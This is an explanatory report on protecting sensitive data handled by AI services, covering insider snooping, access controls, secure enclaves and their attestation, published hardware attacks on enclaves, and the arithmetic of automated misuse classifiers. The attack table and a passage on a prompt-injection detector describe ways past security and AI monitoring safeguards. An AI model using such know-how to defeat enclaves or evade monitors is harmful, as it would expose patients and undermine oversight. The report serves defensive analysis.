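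The NSA's cases show how much detection can depend on luck. Five came to light through the employee's own disclosures or a lie-detector test, and four through reviews of the system's logs. Another was discovered because a woman told a government employee that she thought her lover was listening to her calls. He had been targeting women's phone numbers for about five years. The letter contains no account of how the other two were discovered. The log reviews found all four of their cases in the year they happened, one of them within four days, whereas the man who looked up his girlfriend out of curiosity kept it to himself for seven years.

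Even detected abuse may be missing from public counts. Seven of the 12 NSA employees retired or resigned before the agency could discipline them, and the letter mentions no prosecutions. CERT's collection requires a conviction or a finding of liability, so it would probably contain none of the 12. Verizon attributes some of the recent fall in its figures to changes in which organisations contribute data and how well they can detect malicious insiders.

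The medical centre mentioned earlier flagged 444 employees in seven months and later confirmed that every one of the accesses was a breach. Verizon's contributors, reporting from around the world, found 766 breaches by misuse in a year. The two counts cover different years and use slightly different units. Still, it seems much more likely that most organisations are not looking for misuse than that one hospital had more than half as many offenders as there were such breaches worldwide.

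### What each control stops

**Least privilege** means giving people only the access their job requires. It would have stopped a Ring engineer who worked on outdoor floodlight cameras from being able to watch footage from customers' bedrooms. It can also restrict access to part of a dataset. The NSA employee was able to look up his girlfriend, who was foreign, but when he tried his own home number, the system blocked the search because the number belonged to an American.

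Least privilege is difficult to apply because somebody has to decide what data each job needs and keep those decisions up to date. Verizon describes this as almost impossible in a large cloud system under normal time pressure. When it examined weak passwords and excessive permissions in suppliers' cloud systems, it found that fixing half of the problems had taken almost eight months. Least privilege also doesn't stop people from misusing data they need. A Coinbase support agent can hardly help customers without seeing some account information, although the agent might need only the last four digits of a Social Security number.

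**Time-limited access** opens a record for a particular task and closes it afterwards. An agent might see one customer's account for an hour after the customer asks for help. This prevents browsing and limits what a thief can collect in a day. It also means that people lose their access when they leave, which matters because many of CERT's cases followed a dismissal or resignation. Verizon also recommends reviewing recent activity whenever someone with access to the most sensitive data leaves, and says such reviews have caught numerous breaches. A patient thief can still copy each record as the requests come in. Blocking downloads will not necessarily help, because in CERT's cases insiders took information out on paper 80 times and by word of mouth 42 times.

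**Two-person approval** requires someone else to agree before a record opens. The Ring employee would have struggled to explain to a colleague why he needed hundreds of bedroom videos. But approval fails if the approver is careless or complicit. The first reaction of the Ring employee's supervisor suggests that a busy manager might have approved the requests without checking them, and at TaskUs, if the lawsuit is right, some of the managers took part in the theft. An approver from another team, or better still the customer, is harder to recruit. From February 2019, Ring let most staff open a private video only with the customer's consent.

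**Logging with review** makes snooping likely to be discovered if someone reads the log, though it does not prevent the first look. Part of its value comes from staff knowing they are likely to be caught. *Deterrence approach on the compliance with electronic medical records privacy policy* reports a survey of 303 employees at a Taiwanese medical centre. Those who thought punishment was more certain or more severe were more inclined to follow the privacy rules, and computer monitoring changed the effect of certainty. However, the survey measured stated intentions, and people rarely admit in a survey that they intend to snoop.

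**Decoy records** are fakes that nobody has a work reason to open, such as the file of an invented celebrity patient. Opening one is therefore suspicious, and few of the alerts are false. Decoys work well against people who browse or copy in bulk. A fake camera called "Master Bedroom" would probably have caught the Ring employee within days. Decoys don't catch a jealous spouse who searches for one name, because that search never leads to the fake.

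Most of these controls treat staff as if they will misbehave whenever they can. Osterritter warns that constraints, monitoring and punishment used alone can worsen the threat they are meant to reduce, and recommends combining them with fair treatment and support from managers. Better pay might have made TaskUs agents harder to bribe, though nobody has tested that.

### The hospital trial

The best evidence on deterrence comes from the medical centre with the 444 employees. *Effectiveness of Email Warning on Reducing Hospital Employees’ Unauthorized Access* describes a trial in which researchers chose 219 of them to receive an email on the night of the access. The email said that the employee had opened a patient's record without a known work purpose, and that this was a privacy violation. The other 225 received no email. The hospital disciplined nobody until the trial ended, then applied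 its usual penalties to everyone.

| | Warned by email | Not warned |
|---|---|---|
| Employees | 219 | 225 |
| Employees who did it again | 4 (2%) | 90 (40%) |
| Repeat violations | 4 | 326 |
| Average violations per employee, including the first | 1.02 | 2.45 |

This is a very large effect for an email. Of the 326 repeat violations in the group that received no email, 313 involved the same patient as before, which suggests people were checking up on somebody they knew, such as a relative or colleague, more than trawling through records at random. Some may not have realised this was forbidden, and others may have thought nobody was watching. The email would have corrected either belief.

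There are some reasons to be cautious about this trial. The journal labels it "nonrandomized", although the text says the researchers chose the warned employees at random. MedPath's *The Effectiveness of Email Alerting on Reducing Employees' Unauthorized Access*, a copy of the trial's registration, also describes it as randomised. The registration lists Protenus, which sells software that monitors access to patient records, as the lead sponsor, and one of the three authors, Nick Culbertson, worked there. The paragraph on statistics describes a comparison of hospitals' Medicaid costs, which looks like a leftover from a different paper. The difference between 4 and 90 is too big for a mistake like that to matter, but if the groups differed from the start, that could explain some of the effect.

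The trial has more important limits. Everyone in it had already snooped once, so it shows that warnings stop people from doing it again, not that monitoring stops them from starting. It also counted only what the monitoring system flagged, so a warned employee who asked a friend on the patient's ward to look instead would have counted as a success. And the employees seem to have acted mostly out of curiosity or concern, so there is no reason to expect the same result from someone whom criminals are paying or threatening.

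### How much does full exclusion add?

Of the 223 violations in the warned group, 219 were first offenses, which warning emails could not prevent. Full exclusion would have prevented both these and the repeat offenses. A hospital cannot exclude its own clinicians, but an AI company whose staff do not treat the patients could be shut out of the same notes. The benefit of full exclusion depends on how many people would otherwise have access, and an operator can reduce that number without excluding everyone.

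A rough calculation shows the difference. Suppose an operator is choosing between routine access for 500 staff, emergency access for ten and no access for anyone. I​n every case, a few engineers still maintain the software. The assumptions are:

- Each year, 2% of the people with access snoop for personal reasons. Each makes 2.45 unauthorised lookups if nobody reviews the log, and 1.02 if a warning follows, as in the trial.
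- Each year, criminals bribe or blackmail one in 5,000 of the staff who have routine access. Each of these insiders copies 10,000 records, roughly the number in the Coinbase lawsuit.
- With only ten people to aim at, criminals try harder, and one in 500 gives way each year. But emergency access opens one record at a time and somebody reviews every use, so the thief gets only 100 records.
- Five engineers could secretly change the software to send data out. Each year one in 1,000 such engineers does so, and takes 10,000 records.

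| Arrangement | Snooping lookups per year | Records stolen per year by people with access | Records stolen per year by engineers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 staff, log never reviewed | 24.5 | 1,000 | 50 |
| 500 staff, log reviewed and warnings sent | 10.2 | 1,000 | 50 |
| 10 staff with emergency access | 0.2 | 2 | 50 |
| No staff access | 0 | 0 | 50 |

These figures are long-run averages. For example, 1,000 stolen records a year represents one theft of 10,000 records every ten years. The inputs are guesses, except for the two figures from the trial and the size of the theft, so the comparison between rows matters more than any single number.

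Cutting the number of people with access from 500 to ten removes about 98% of the snooping that remains after warnings, and 95% of the expected theft, including theft by engineers. Shutting out the last ten prevents one snooping lookup every five years and reduces expected theft from 52 records a year to 50. On these assumptions, limiting access to ten people provides nearly all the benefit of removing it entirely.

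That result depends on emergency access being tightly restricted. If nobody reviews its use and a bribed employee can copy 10,000 records, the expected theft by the ten employees rises from 2 records a year to 200, which makes the case for full exclusion much stronger. The result also depends on how few people use the override. If 225 of the operator's 500 staff used it, the same share as in the Norwegian hospital study, and they posed the same risks as staff with routine access, we would expect about 4.6 snooping lookups and 450 stolen records a year. An operator that cannot keep emergency access rare may do better to remove it.

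The engineers' column stays the same throughout, and in practice the risk from engineers might grow. Criminals who can no longer bribe a support agent may offer more to someone who can alter the software. Something similar happened at Ring in February 2018, the same month the company restricted its engineers to videos they had a business need to see. A contractor in Ukraine built an unauthorised route into Ring's services to try to reach customers' videos, and Ring found out only because an employee reported it. Removing staff permissions therefore achieves less than it appears to unless something also constrains the people who control the machines, as secure enclaves are meant to do.

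The calculation also treats every record as equally sensitive. That is reasonable for stolen account details, where the harm grows with the number of victims, but not for espionage. A government hunting a critic may need only one account, so a cap of 100 records would not protect the critic, and a warning email would arrive too late. Removing access for the last ten people could therefore be well worth it for such data, even if it prevented only one lookup in five years. Doing the same for the hospital's routine complaints about missing allergies would prevent very little abuse, and the operator would lose the ten people who could read the notes and find the fault.

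## How does a secure enclave keep its operator out?

In the calculation above, five engineers remained a risk however many other staff lost their access, because they control the servers and can normally copy the memory or change the programs. A secure enclave is designed to prevent this by using hardware to isolate part of the computer. It also lets outsiders check which software will read their data, so they don't have to rely entirely on the company's word.

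Messaging apps such as Signal and WhatsApp keep their operators out with end-to-end encryption, in which only the sender and the recipient hold the keys. Knodel, Fábrega and colleagues (2024) explain in *How To Think About End-To-End Encryption and AI* that nobody else may learn anything about a message's contents, not even whether it includes a particular word. An AI assistant on a distant server cannot easily offer this guarantee, because the server has to read the overdose notes to summarise them. An enclave offers a weaker guarantee. The server decrypts the notes, but only in a part of the machine that its administrators should be unable to open.

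### From start-up to erasure

Suppose the company behind the hospital's assistant moves its model into an enclave. Designs differ in detail, but most follow roughly the same sequence.

A secure enclave first isolates its contents from the operator. A cloud server usually runs several virtual machines, which behave like separate computers, under a control program called a hypervisor. Whoever controls the hypervisor can normally read all of them. With Intel's TDX and AMD's SEV-SNP, two widely used enclave technologies, the processor prevents this by encrypting a protected virtual machine's memory, keeping the keys from the hypervisor and restricting what the hypervisor can do to that memory. It also disables the debugging tools that would let an engineer pause the program and look inside.

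As the protected machine starts, its chip computes a hash of the software. This short fingerprint changes if anyone alters even one character of the program. The chip then puts the fingerprint in a report and signs it with a key that the chip's manufacturer vouches for. The signed report, called a remote attestation, lets a distant party check which software the enclave is running.

The hospital's computer now has a genuine fingerprint but must still check whether it belongs to acceptable software. The operator could supply a list of acceptable fingerprints, but it could also add a spying version of the software to that list and use it for one hospital. A transparency log makes this harder because it is a public, append-only record in which outsiders can detect removed or altered entries. If the hospital's computer connects only to servers whose fingerprints are in the log, the operator can't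 use a spying version without listing it where other people may find it.

Once the check succeeds, the hospital's computer encrypts the notes so that only the attested enclave can decrypt them. Some designs keep the decryption key in a separate key service, which releases it to the enclave after checking the attestation.

The enclave then decrypts the notes and runs the model. Large models run on graphics processors (GPUs), which are separate from the main processor, so the protection has to cover them too. NVIDIA's H100 and later GPUs have a confidential mode for this. *When Agents Handle Secrets*, a 2026 survey, points out that the H100 still depends on a trustworthy Intel or AMD processor beside it, and gives no reason to think that a GPU can make up for a broken main processor.

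Finally, the software deletes the notes after it replies. The hospital cannot watch this happen, so it infers the deletion from knowing which program was running and what that program does.

| Step | What the hospital gains | Whom it must still trust |
|---|---|---|
| Isolation | Administrators cannot read the notes in memory | The chip's designers, and anyone who can touch the hardware |
| Measurement | A fingerprint of the software that started | The firmware that takes the fingerprint |
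| Attestation | Evidence that the fingerprint came from a genuine chip | The manufacturer, which vouches for the signing key |
| Log check | Evidence that the operator has publicly listed this version | Outsiders who inspect the software, and whoever wrote the program that does the check |
| Key release | Only the approved enclave can decrypt the notes | Whoever runs the key service, if there is one |
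| Processing | A summary that no employee had to read | The authors of the program and the trainers of the model |
| Erasure | Nothing for a later thief to take | The authors of the program |

The hospital therefore still trusts many people. The advantage is that most of them work for different organisations and few need to handle its notes.

### Apple's and Google's versions

Apple introduced Private Cloud Compute in 2024 to handle AI requests that are too demanding for an iPhone. Apple's *Private Cloud Compute* sets out five requirements:

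- **Stateless computation**: the servers use personal data only to answer the request, and keep none of it afterwards.
- **Enforceable guarantees**: technology enforces the promises, without relying on outside components whose behaviour is hard to analyse.
- **No privileged runtime access**: staff have no way round the protections, even during a serious outage.
- **Non-targetability**: an attacker cannot go after one chosen user without attacking the system broadly.
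- **Verifiable transparency**: outside researchers can check the promises and confirm that the software they inspected is the software in use.

The third requirement rules out all emergency access because, according to Apple, it is very hard to limit what administrators do once they are inside a live system. Someone rescuing data from a failing server might copy users' requests by accident, and criminals try to steal administrators' credentials because they give so much access. Apple therefore left out remote shells, the tools engineers use to type commands into a distant machine. This makes the case for full exclusion stronger than it was in the earlier calculation, where emergency access opened one record at a time. An engineer repairing a running server might see everything that passes through it.

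Non-targetability deals with attackers who break into a server. An outside company relays each request so that Apple's servers do not see the user's internet address, and the request carries a single-use credential that does not identify the user. The device encrypts the request for only some of the servers. For example, if there were 1,000 servers and each request were encrypted for 20 of them, an attacker who controlled one server could decrypt at most 2% of requests and could not choose whose they were.

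This protects a single request much better than it protects a person who appears in many. If doctors sent 50 separate requests about the overdose patient, and each went to a new random set of servers, the thief would have about a 64% chance of being able to read at least one (1 − 0.98⁵⁰). Hiding the doctor's identity wouldn't protect the patient, whose name is in the text.

For verifiable transparency, Apple publishes the compiled software of every production version, and its devices send data only to servers whose software fingerprints appear in the log. *Trustworthy privacy for AI*, a commentary on Apple's and Meta's systems, values this mainly as a defence against governments that order a company to install a back door. Complying in secret would be much harder if devices rejected unlisted software. The argument is good, but the defence has gaps. Apple allows itself up to 90 days to publish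 a version after logging it, so a device may trust a fingerprint before any outsider has seen the software behind it. Apple publishes only part of the source code, so researchers have to work out much of what the compiled programs do. Apple also writes the operating system on the phone that performs the check.

In 2026, Apple extended the system to Google's data centres, using NVIDIA's GPUs, Intel's processors and a Google security chip. Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* keeps the five requirements and adds a ledger of all the Google Cloud hardware in the system. The ledger is append-only and cryptographically verifiable, like a transparency log. If tampering with a component could leak user data, its attestation must rest on chips from at least two independent vendors. A thief who extracted Intel's signing key would still lack the other vendor's. Apple was phasing in these protections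 during a summer preview, and it alone approves the software.

Google announced its own service, Private AI Compute, in November 2025. It runs Google's Gemini models on TPUs, Google's AI chips. Like Apple, Google combines isolation with attestation and says that its own staff cannot see the data. At launch it had released a summary of an audit by the security company NCC Group but not the source code, so outsiders could check less than with Apple's system. Google designs the chips, owns the data centres and trains the models, so a user who distrusts Google as a company, and not just its individual employees, has fewer independent parties to rely on.

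### Three parties who distrust one another

Many AI companies rent their servers, so the cloud provider might also read the data. *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), by Anthropic and the AI security company Pattern Labs, sets out design principles for this situation. In the hospital example, the hospital is the data owner, the AI company is the model owner and the cloud provider is the service provider.

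Each party guards against theft by the other two. The hospital wants to hide its notes from both companies. The AI company wants to hide the model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, because anyone who copied them could run the model. The cloud provider wants to assure both customers that it can read neither the notes nor the weights.

The proposed solution is a fairly simple program that loads and runs a model inside the enclave. The weights arrive encrypted, and the program obtains the key by showing its attestation to a key service. The notes arrive encrypted too, and the program decrypts them, runs the model and returns the answer encrypted. Because the program itself contains no secrets, all three parties can read its source code and check that it leaks nothing.

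They also need to know that the running program came from that source code. An AI company that compiles the program could add a few lines that copy the notes, and a cloud provider that compiles it could add lines that copy the weights. The cleanest remedy is a reproducible build, which produces exactly the same file whoever carries it out. Each party compiles the source itself and compares the result with the published file. Otherwise, specialists can use analysis tools to compare the compiled program with the source, or everyone can rely on a program that an outside group has built and vouched for.

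The design treats protecting the model and protecting the data as separate choices. A service can fully protect the weights while the cloud provider decrypts the notes on their way to the enclave. The AI company might call this "confidential inference", and in one sense it would be, but the hospital would have gained little. Pattern Labs and Anthropic also make it optional to let the data owner check the program. Without that check, the notes may still be confidential, but the hospital has to trust the AI company's claim that they are. A hospital offered a "confidential" service should therefore ask where its notes first become readable and whether its own computers verify the attestation.

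Key services create a new kind of privileged insider. A service can have a rule that only an approved enclave may use a key, but somebody has permission to edit the rule and could add an exception. If the cloud provider runs the key service, its staff may be able to do this too. For the most dangerous models, the key can be kept inside an enclave from the start, and even the company that trained the model may have no access to the weights. This removes one route for thieves but requires more engineering.

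Staff who cannot read any of the data usually still have some control over the machines that process it. Cloud administrators can shut down, duplicate or reconfigure a customer's machines through separate management tools. An enclave can therefore stop an administrator from reading the overdose notes without guaranteeing that the service will keep running.

### Why not compute on encrypted data?

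Homomorphic encryption would remove the need for an enclave, because the server would compute on the notes without decrypting them. As a simplified example, suppose the hospital wants a server to add 12 and 20 without learning either number. The hospital multiplies both by a secret number, 7, and sends the server 84 and 140. The server returns their sum, 224, and the hospital divides it by 7 to get 32. This scheme is easy to break, but secure schemes also let a server do arithmetic on encrypted numbers.

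Multiplication is harder. If the server multiplies 84 by 140, the secret factor appears twice, and the hospital must divide the result by 49. After another multiplication, it would have to divide by 343. In real schemes, random noise in the encrypted numbers builds up in a similar way until the answer becomes unreadable, unless the server regularly runs a clean-up step that takes a lot of computation. The encrypted numbers are also much larger than the originals. A language model does more than add and multiply, so the server has to approximate the remaining steps using those two operations.

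The largest models have hundreds of billions of weights or more, and the server uses many of them to produce each word. The security company Trail of Bits concluded in *PCC* (2024) that homomorphic encryption did not scale to large language models, which is why Apple's servers need the unencrypted request. Pattern Labs and Anthropic reached the same view a year later but did not quantify the slowdown, which would depend heavily on the model and the encryption scheme.

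Enclaves, by contrast, now slow processing very little. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) reports that, after some changes to software and settings, confidential processing ran almost as fast as ordinary processing. It also argues that most operators would give up confidentiality if keeping it halved their output. If that is right, homomorphic encryption will need to become far faster before an AI company would choose it for a large model.

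Speed aside, homomorphic encryption would change who can see misuse. A classifier running on encrypted notes would produce an encrypted alert that only the hospital could open, so the operator would learn nothing unless the hospital passed the alert on. The encryption also does not by itself prove that the server ran the right model, so the hospital would still want evidence that it did.

### Attacks on the hardware

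Enclaves depend on chips working as their manufacturers promise, and since 2025 researchers have repeatedly defeated the chips' protections. Part of the cause is a tradeoff between how much memory is protected and how strongly. Earlier Intel enclaves on personal computers protected up to 512 megabytes and gave stronger guarantees. To protect up to a terabyte on servers, Intel adopted a simpler method that always encrypts the same data at the same memory location to the same text, so an observer can learn something when the encrypted text repeats. The newer server designs also do not check that encrypted data is up to date, so a processor may accept an old value as current.

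Three attacks in 2025 exploited weaknesses in this memory encryption using an interposer, a small circuit board that sits between the processor and its memory:

- **WireTap** extracted a key that Intel's SGX enclaves use for attestation, according to SecurityWeek's *WireTap Attack Breaks Intel SGX Security*.
- **Battering RAM** reached protected memory on both Intel and AMD servers. KU Leuven, whose researchers built the device with colleagues from the University of Birmingham, noted that it could work through data-centre maintenance staff and leave no trace.
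- **TEE.fail** brought the threat to newer servers with DDR5 memory. Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026), in *TEE.fail*, describe extracting an attestation key from an Intel machine whose status was fully up to date. With it, they could produce valid-looking attestations for programs that had no protection at all. They also passed off an NVIDIA attestation from another computer as their own.

A stolen attestation key does more damage than a stolen set of notes, because the thief can use it to make an ordinary computer look like an enclave to anyone who checks only the signature.

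The manufacturers replied that they do not promise these products will stop physical attacks. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) repeats the company's position on the earlier attacks, and AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) announces that AMD plans no fix. According to Chuang and colleagues, Intel has also indicated that it cannot change the memory encryption on existing chips with an update.

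In *DDRop* (2026), De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues built an interposer that makes a server keep using old data. They used it on Intel machines to read protected memory and forge attestations. Unlike the TEE.fail equipment, it is compact and runs at the memory's full speed, so it is harder to notice. *New DDRop Attack Breaks Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP Confidential Computing* (The Hacker News, 2026) describes it as the first active attack of this kind on DDR5 memory.

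Other attacks don't require tampering with the memory modules. *Mior* (2026) presents a software-only attack on AMD's enclaves that lets a malicious hypervisor read and change protected memory or forge attestations. The attack gave access to a protected machine's memory in all 1,000 test attempts, according to The Hacker News' *New Mior and Skyfall Attacks Let Rogue Cloud Hosts Steal Secrets* (2026). *SKYFALL* shows how privileged software can recover data that a protected machine leaves behind inside the processor. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) demonstrates that software alone can steal the root secret behind the attestation keys of AMD's older "Milan" server chips.

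| Attack | Access needed | Parts | Chips | Manufacturers' response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WireTap (2025) | Physical access to the server | Under $1,000 | Intel, with DDR4 memory | Out of scope |
| Battering RAM (2025) | Limited physical access | Under €50 | Intel and AMD, with DDR4 | Intel: out of scope |
| TEE.fail (2025) | Physical access and control of the server's software | Under $1,000 | Intel and AMD, with DDR5 | Out of scope; AMD plans no fix |
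| DDRop (2026) | One brief visit and control of the server's software | $159 | Intel and AMD, with DDR5 | Researchers told both companies before publishing |
| Mior (2026) | Control of the hypervisor, start-up firmware and an attached device such as a GPU | No interposer | AMD; tested on one recent chip | AMD lists a firmware fix |
| Skyfall (2026) | Control of the hypervisor | No interposer | AMD | AMD lists a fix in the processor's microcode |

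Anyone can afford the parts, but getting to the machine is hard, so it matters whom the enclave is meant to exclude. If an AI company rents its servers, its engineers normally control neither the hypervisor nor the building, and they would need help from inside the cloud provider to use any of these attacks. If the company owns the data centre, it employs people in both roles. DDRop would then require either one employee with both kinds of access or two who cooperate, which is still a considerable barrier to a curious engineer.

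A secure enclave cannot keep out the company that runs it if that company decides to read the data. Chuang and colleagues point out that manufacturers in effect tell customers to trust whoever guards the server, although many customers buy enclaves because they do not want to trust the cloud provider. A government that can compel physical access is in much the same position as the company. Enclaves therefore protect much better against individual insiders than against the operator as an organisation.

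An ordinary attestation does not reveal where a server is, so several proposed defences try to establish its location. SC Media's *Confidential computing's remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026) reports research, led by Muhammad Usama Sardar of TU Dresden, on attackers who silently redirect a connection from a genuine server to a compromised one. The researchers tried seven ways of tying the attestation to the connection, and none prevented the redirection. Meta's Private Processing for WhatsApp was among the affected systems.

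In *TEE Anchor*, Sakurai (2026) proposes that an organisation sign a certificate for the unique number of every chip it owns. The hospital's computer could then confirm that the chip in the attestation belongs to a particular cloud provider, and the extra check takes about five thousandths of a second. Intel offers a similar scheme for its own chips. This should stop a thief from passing off a machine in a garage as one in a guarded data centre. But Sakurai explicitly leaves out attackers who can reach the organisation's own machines. The operator can reach them, so a certificate showing that the notes are in the operator's building does little to reassure a hospital that fears the operator.

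AMD promises protection from a malicious hypervisor, so it treats Mior and Skyfall, unlike the interposer attacks, as faults and issues fixes for them. Customers can reasonably expect AMD to fix such flaws, though more will probably appear.

### What attestation does not prove

Even on flawless hardware, an attestation for the hospital's assistant would show only that a genuine chip had started a program with a particular fingerprint. The attestation would still be valid if the program left every allergy out of its summaries. An attacker might also exploit a bug in the running program without changing the start-up fingerprint.

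Attestation does not show that a program is harmless. A version that sent every mention of an overdose to an insurer could still have a valid fingerprint and an entry in the log. The log would help only if somebody inspected that version, understood what it did and objected. One competent inspector could do this for many hospitals.

AI models make inspection harder. In the three-party design, everyone can read the program that loads the model, but the AI company keeps the weights secret. The weights largely determine whether a summary includes the allergy, or whether a classifier mistakes a discharge summary for a poisoning plan. Even if the company published them, someone would still have to test the model, because nobody can tell from billions of numbers how it will treat a particular patient's notes.

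Attestation doesn't show that a classifier is fair, either. If a classifier raises false alarms more often when notes are in Spanish, attestation could prove that every hospital gets exactly the same biased classifier. Attestation doesn't replace testing, but if independent testers examine a version and find it acceptable, it can show that the operator is still using that version. This is why auditors are interested in enclaves.

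An enclave may also be programmed to let information out. For example, its software might send the operator "self-harm, high severity" whenever it detects an overdose. Attestation can confirm that the software follows this rule and sends nothing more, but each alert still reveals something about the content of the notes, which end-to-end encryption doesn't allow. Knodel and colleagues consider AI processing compatible with end-to-end encryption only if no third party can see or use the content and the system uses it exclusively for that user's requests. Screening for the operator fails the second condition, however good the hardware is. An operator may have good reasons to screen, but it shouldn't describe the result as end-to-end encrypted.

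### What the operator gives up

Confidential mode now causes only a small loss of speed. Earlier studies cited in *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX* (2026) found that moving data between the main processor and the GPU was an important source of delay, and that switching between models took longer in confidential mode. An operator can make up for this by buying some spare capacity, but it is harder to replace what engineers used to learn from looking at live systems.

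The most obvious drawback is that debugging becomes harder. When the hospital complains about the missing allergy, the support engineer cannot open the request. The hospital can send the notes again, but the language model may answer differently the second time and include the allergy. Engineers can try to reproduce the fault with invented patients, which works if they guess what was unusual about the real one.

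Apple allows its servers to send out only logs and measurements that staff have specified and reviewed in advance. A count of summaries with no allergy section would have revealed the hospital's problem, but only if someone had thought to include it. Adding it later means writing a new version of the software, reviewing it for leaks and entering its fingerprint in the log. An engineer could add the same count to an ordinary service in an afternoon.

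After a break-in, investigators usually want copies of a server's memory and detailed records of what it did. Apple deliberately designed its servers to provide neither. They discard the keys to their working storage at every restart, so restarting a suspect machine destroys evidence along with users' data. Apple gives researchers a simulated server to run on a Mac, and has announced access to live servers in a special research mode. These help people find faults in the software, but they cannot show which patients' notes an intruder read. The operator may therefore have to warn every hospital that might have been affected.

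Updates take longer and need more care. Every change to the enclave program produces a new fingerprint, which the operator has to publish before devices will accept the new version. The operator must also revoke the old version's access to keys. Otherwise an attacker could start an outdated enclave with a known security hole and use it to decrypt data, an attack that Pattern Labs and Anthropic call "Bring Your Own Vulnerable Enclave". They advise keeping the enclave program general enough to run many models, so that it rarely needs to change. Whoever approves the remaining changes has considerable power over everyone's data.

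Some repairs also depend on other companies. AMD lists firmware against Mior dated 12 August 2026. But according to The Hacker News, AMD planned to send platform firmware to server makers only in December, a month after the attack became public. Attestation lets a hospital's computer refuse servers that lack the latest firmware. If none of the operator's servers has it yet, the hospital must either send its notes to machines with a known weakness or do without the assistant until the update arrives.

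## Can automated monitoring work if no person checks its alerts?

An enclave's software can alert the operator without revealing the conversation that triggered the alert. Whether the operator can safely act on it depends on how often alerts are wrong. When misuse is rare, most alerts are wrong, even if the classifier is very good.

### The arithmetic of alerts

Suppose an AI company handles 10 million conversations, and in 100 of them somebody is seriously trying to misuse the assistant, for example to plan a poisoning. The classifier catches 95% of these and wrongly flags only 0.1% of the rest. It raises 95 true alerts and about 10,000 false ones, so fewer than one alert in 100 is correct. If the company automatically suspended every flagged account, it would suspend about 105 innocent users for each guilty one, and the doctor with the overdose notes could easily be among them.

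Catching all 100 real cases would barely help, because it would add only five true alerts and leave the 10,000 false ones. Such a large share of the alerts is false mainly because misuse is rare. If 10,000 of the 10 million conversations were misuse, about half of the same classifier's alerts would be correct.

A second classifier can remove most of the false alerts. Suppose it runs only on the flagged conversations, keeps 95% of the true alerts and wrongly keeps 1% of the false ones. If its errors are independent of the first classifier's, about 90 true alerts and 100 false ones remain, so nearly half are correct. However, the two classifiers together miss about ten real cases, up from five with the first alone.

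Independence here means that harmless conversations flagged by the first classifier are no more likely than other harmless conversations to be flagged by the second. This is often untrue, because different classifiers tend to make mistakes on the same conversations. Suppose 2,000 of the 10,000 false alerts come from clinical notes about overdoses, and the second classifier wrongly keeps half of those but only 1% of the other 8,000. That leaves 1,080 false alerts, more than ten times the 100 that would remain if the errors were independent.

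| Arrangement | True alerts | False alerts | Share of alerts that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| One classifier | 95 | 10,000 | 0.9% |
| Two classifiers with independent errors | 90 | 100 | 47% |
| Two classifiers that both misread clinical notes | 90 | 1,080 | 8% |

A second classifier used in this way also cannot recover cases the first one missed. The company could instead run both on every conversation and raise an alert if either flagged it. If their errors were independent, the two would miss only one in 400 real cases, but the second classifier would wrongly flag about 100,000 conversations.

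Developers can make the classifiers' errors more independent by giving each classifier different evidence. Anthropic combines a classifier that reads the text with a probe, a small program that reads the model's internal activity while it answers. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that each detects things the other misses. Training on different data should help too, though much of the relevant data may come from a single source. OpenAI trained its 2026 classifier for images of child sexual abuse with data from the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children, the US clearinghouse for such reports. *OpenAI's Model Card is a Great Step Forward for Child Safety* (Rodriguez, Matias and colleagues, 2026) reports that the classifier caught about 61% of the abuse images tagged as showing Black people, compared with 85% to 90% for the other groups reported. A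 second classifier trained on the same data might well miss many of the same images.

### How accurate are real classifiers?

Anthropic's filter for requests about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons has a lower false-alarm rate than the classifier in our example. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a first stage that uses little compute to screen every exchange and passes suspicious ones to a stronger second stage. In one version, the first stage passed on about 10% of the traffic. At that rate, it would pass on a million of the 10 million conversations in our example, far too many for people to read.

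The finished system flagged 0.05% of real traffic, compared with 0.38% for the previous generation. On 10 million conversations, 0.05% would be about 5,000 false alerts. Even if the filter caught all 100 real cases, only about 2% of its alerts would be right. These estimates are rough because a conversation can contain several exchanges. This error rate is tolerable when a false alert only denies a harmless user one reply, but it would not be if each alert closed an account or sent the police to someone's home.

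Laboratory results can look much better than this but be a worse guide to real use, because harmful requests can make up a far larger share of the test data. *A Biosecurity Agent* (2025) reports a filter whose alerts were right 90% of the time. It caught 60% of harmful requests and wrongly flagged 6.7% of harmless ones. Those figures are consistent only if about half of the test requests were harmful. Among our 10 million conversations, the same filter would raise about 670,000 false alerts and 60 true ones, so roughly one alert in 11,000 would be right.

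The F1 score, another common measure, also depends on how common harm is in the test, because it combines the share of alerts that are right with the share of harmful cases caught. OpenAI published F1 scores of 79% to 83% on two public test sets for gpt-oss-safeguard, a model that checks content against a written policy. An operator cannot work out from those scores how many false alerts to expect.

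A published accuracy figure may also leave out how much of the work people do. *Evaluating a Layered Prompt-Injection Defence for the Model Context Protocol* (2026) examines a detector for prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text that an AI system will read. The detector can allow an item, block it or refer it to a person. In one configuration, it caught 94.77% of attacks if referrals counted as catches, but only 0.80% if they did not, and it referred 68.5% of all traffic to a reviewer. An operator that removed the reviewers would have almost no protection.

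Some classifiers do much better in use. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Releases Free CSAM Detection Tool and ChatGPT Warnings* (2026) reports results from early users of OpenAI's child-abuse image classifier. At one company, reviewers confirmed 72% of the high-confidence flags as previously unknown abuse images. At another, one flagged case in four led to a ban. Using only high-confidence flags makes alerts more reliable but usually misses more real cases. We know the 72% figure only because people looked at the images.

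### What human review adds

A reviewer's most obvious job is to clear false alerts. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) says the company's reviewers look at the surrounding conversation and at patterns of behaviour over time, because automated systems may miss intent or nuance. They can then dismiss the flag, act on it or escalate it. A reviewer who opened the overdose notes would probably see within a minute that they were a discharge summary.

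Having people check alerts becomes practical once software has done most of the sorting. At five minutes per alert, reading the first classifier's 10,095 alerts would take about 840 hours, while reading the roughly 190 left by two independent classifiers would take about 16.

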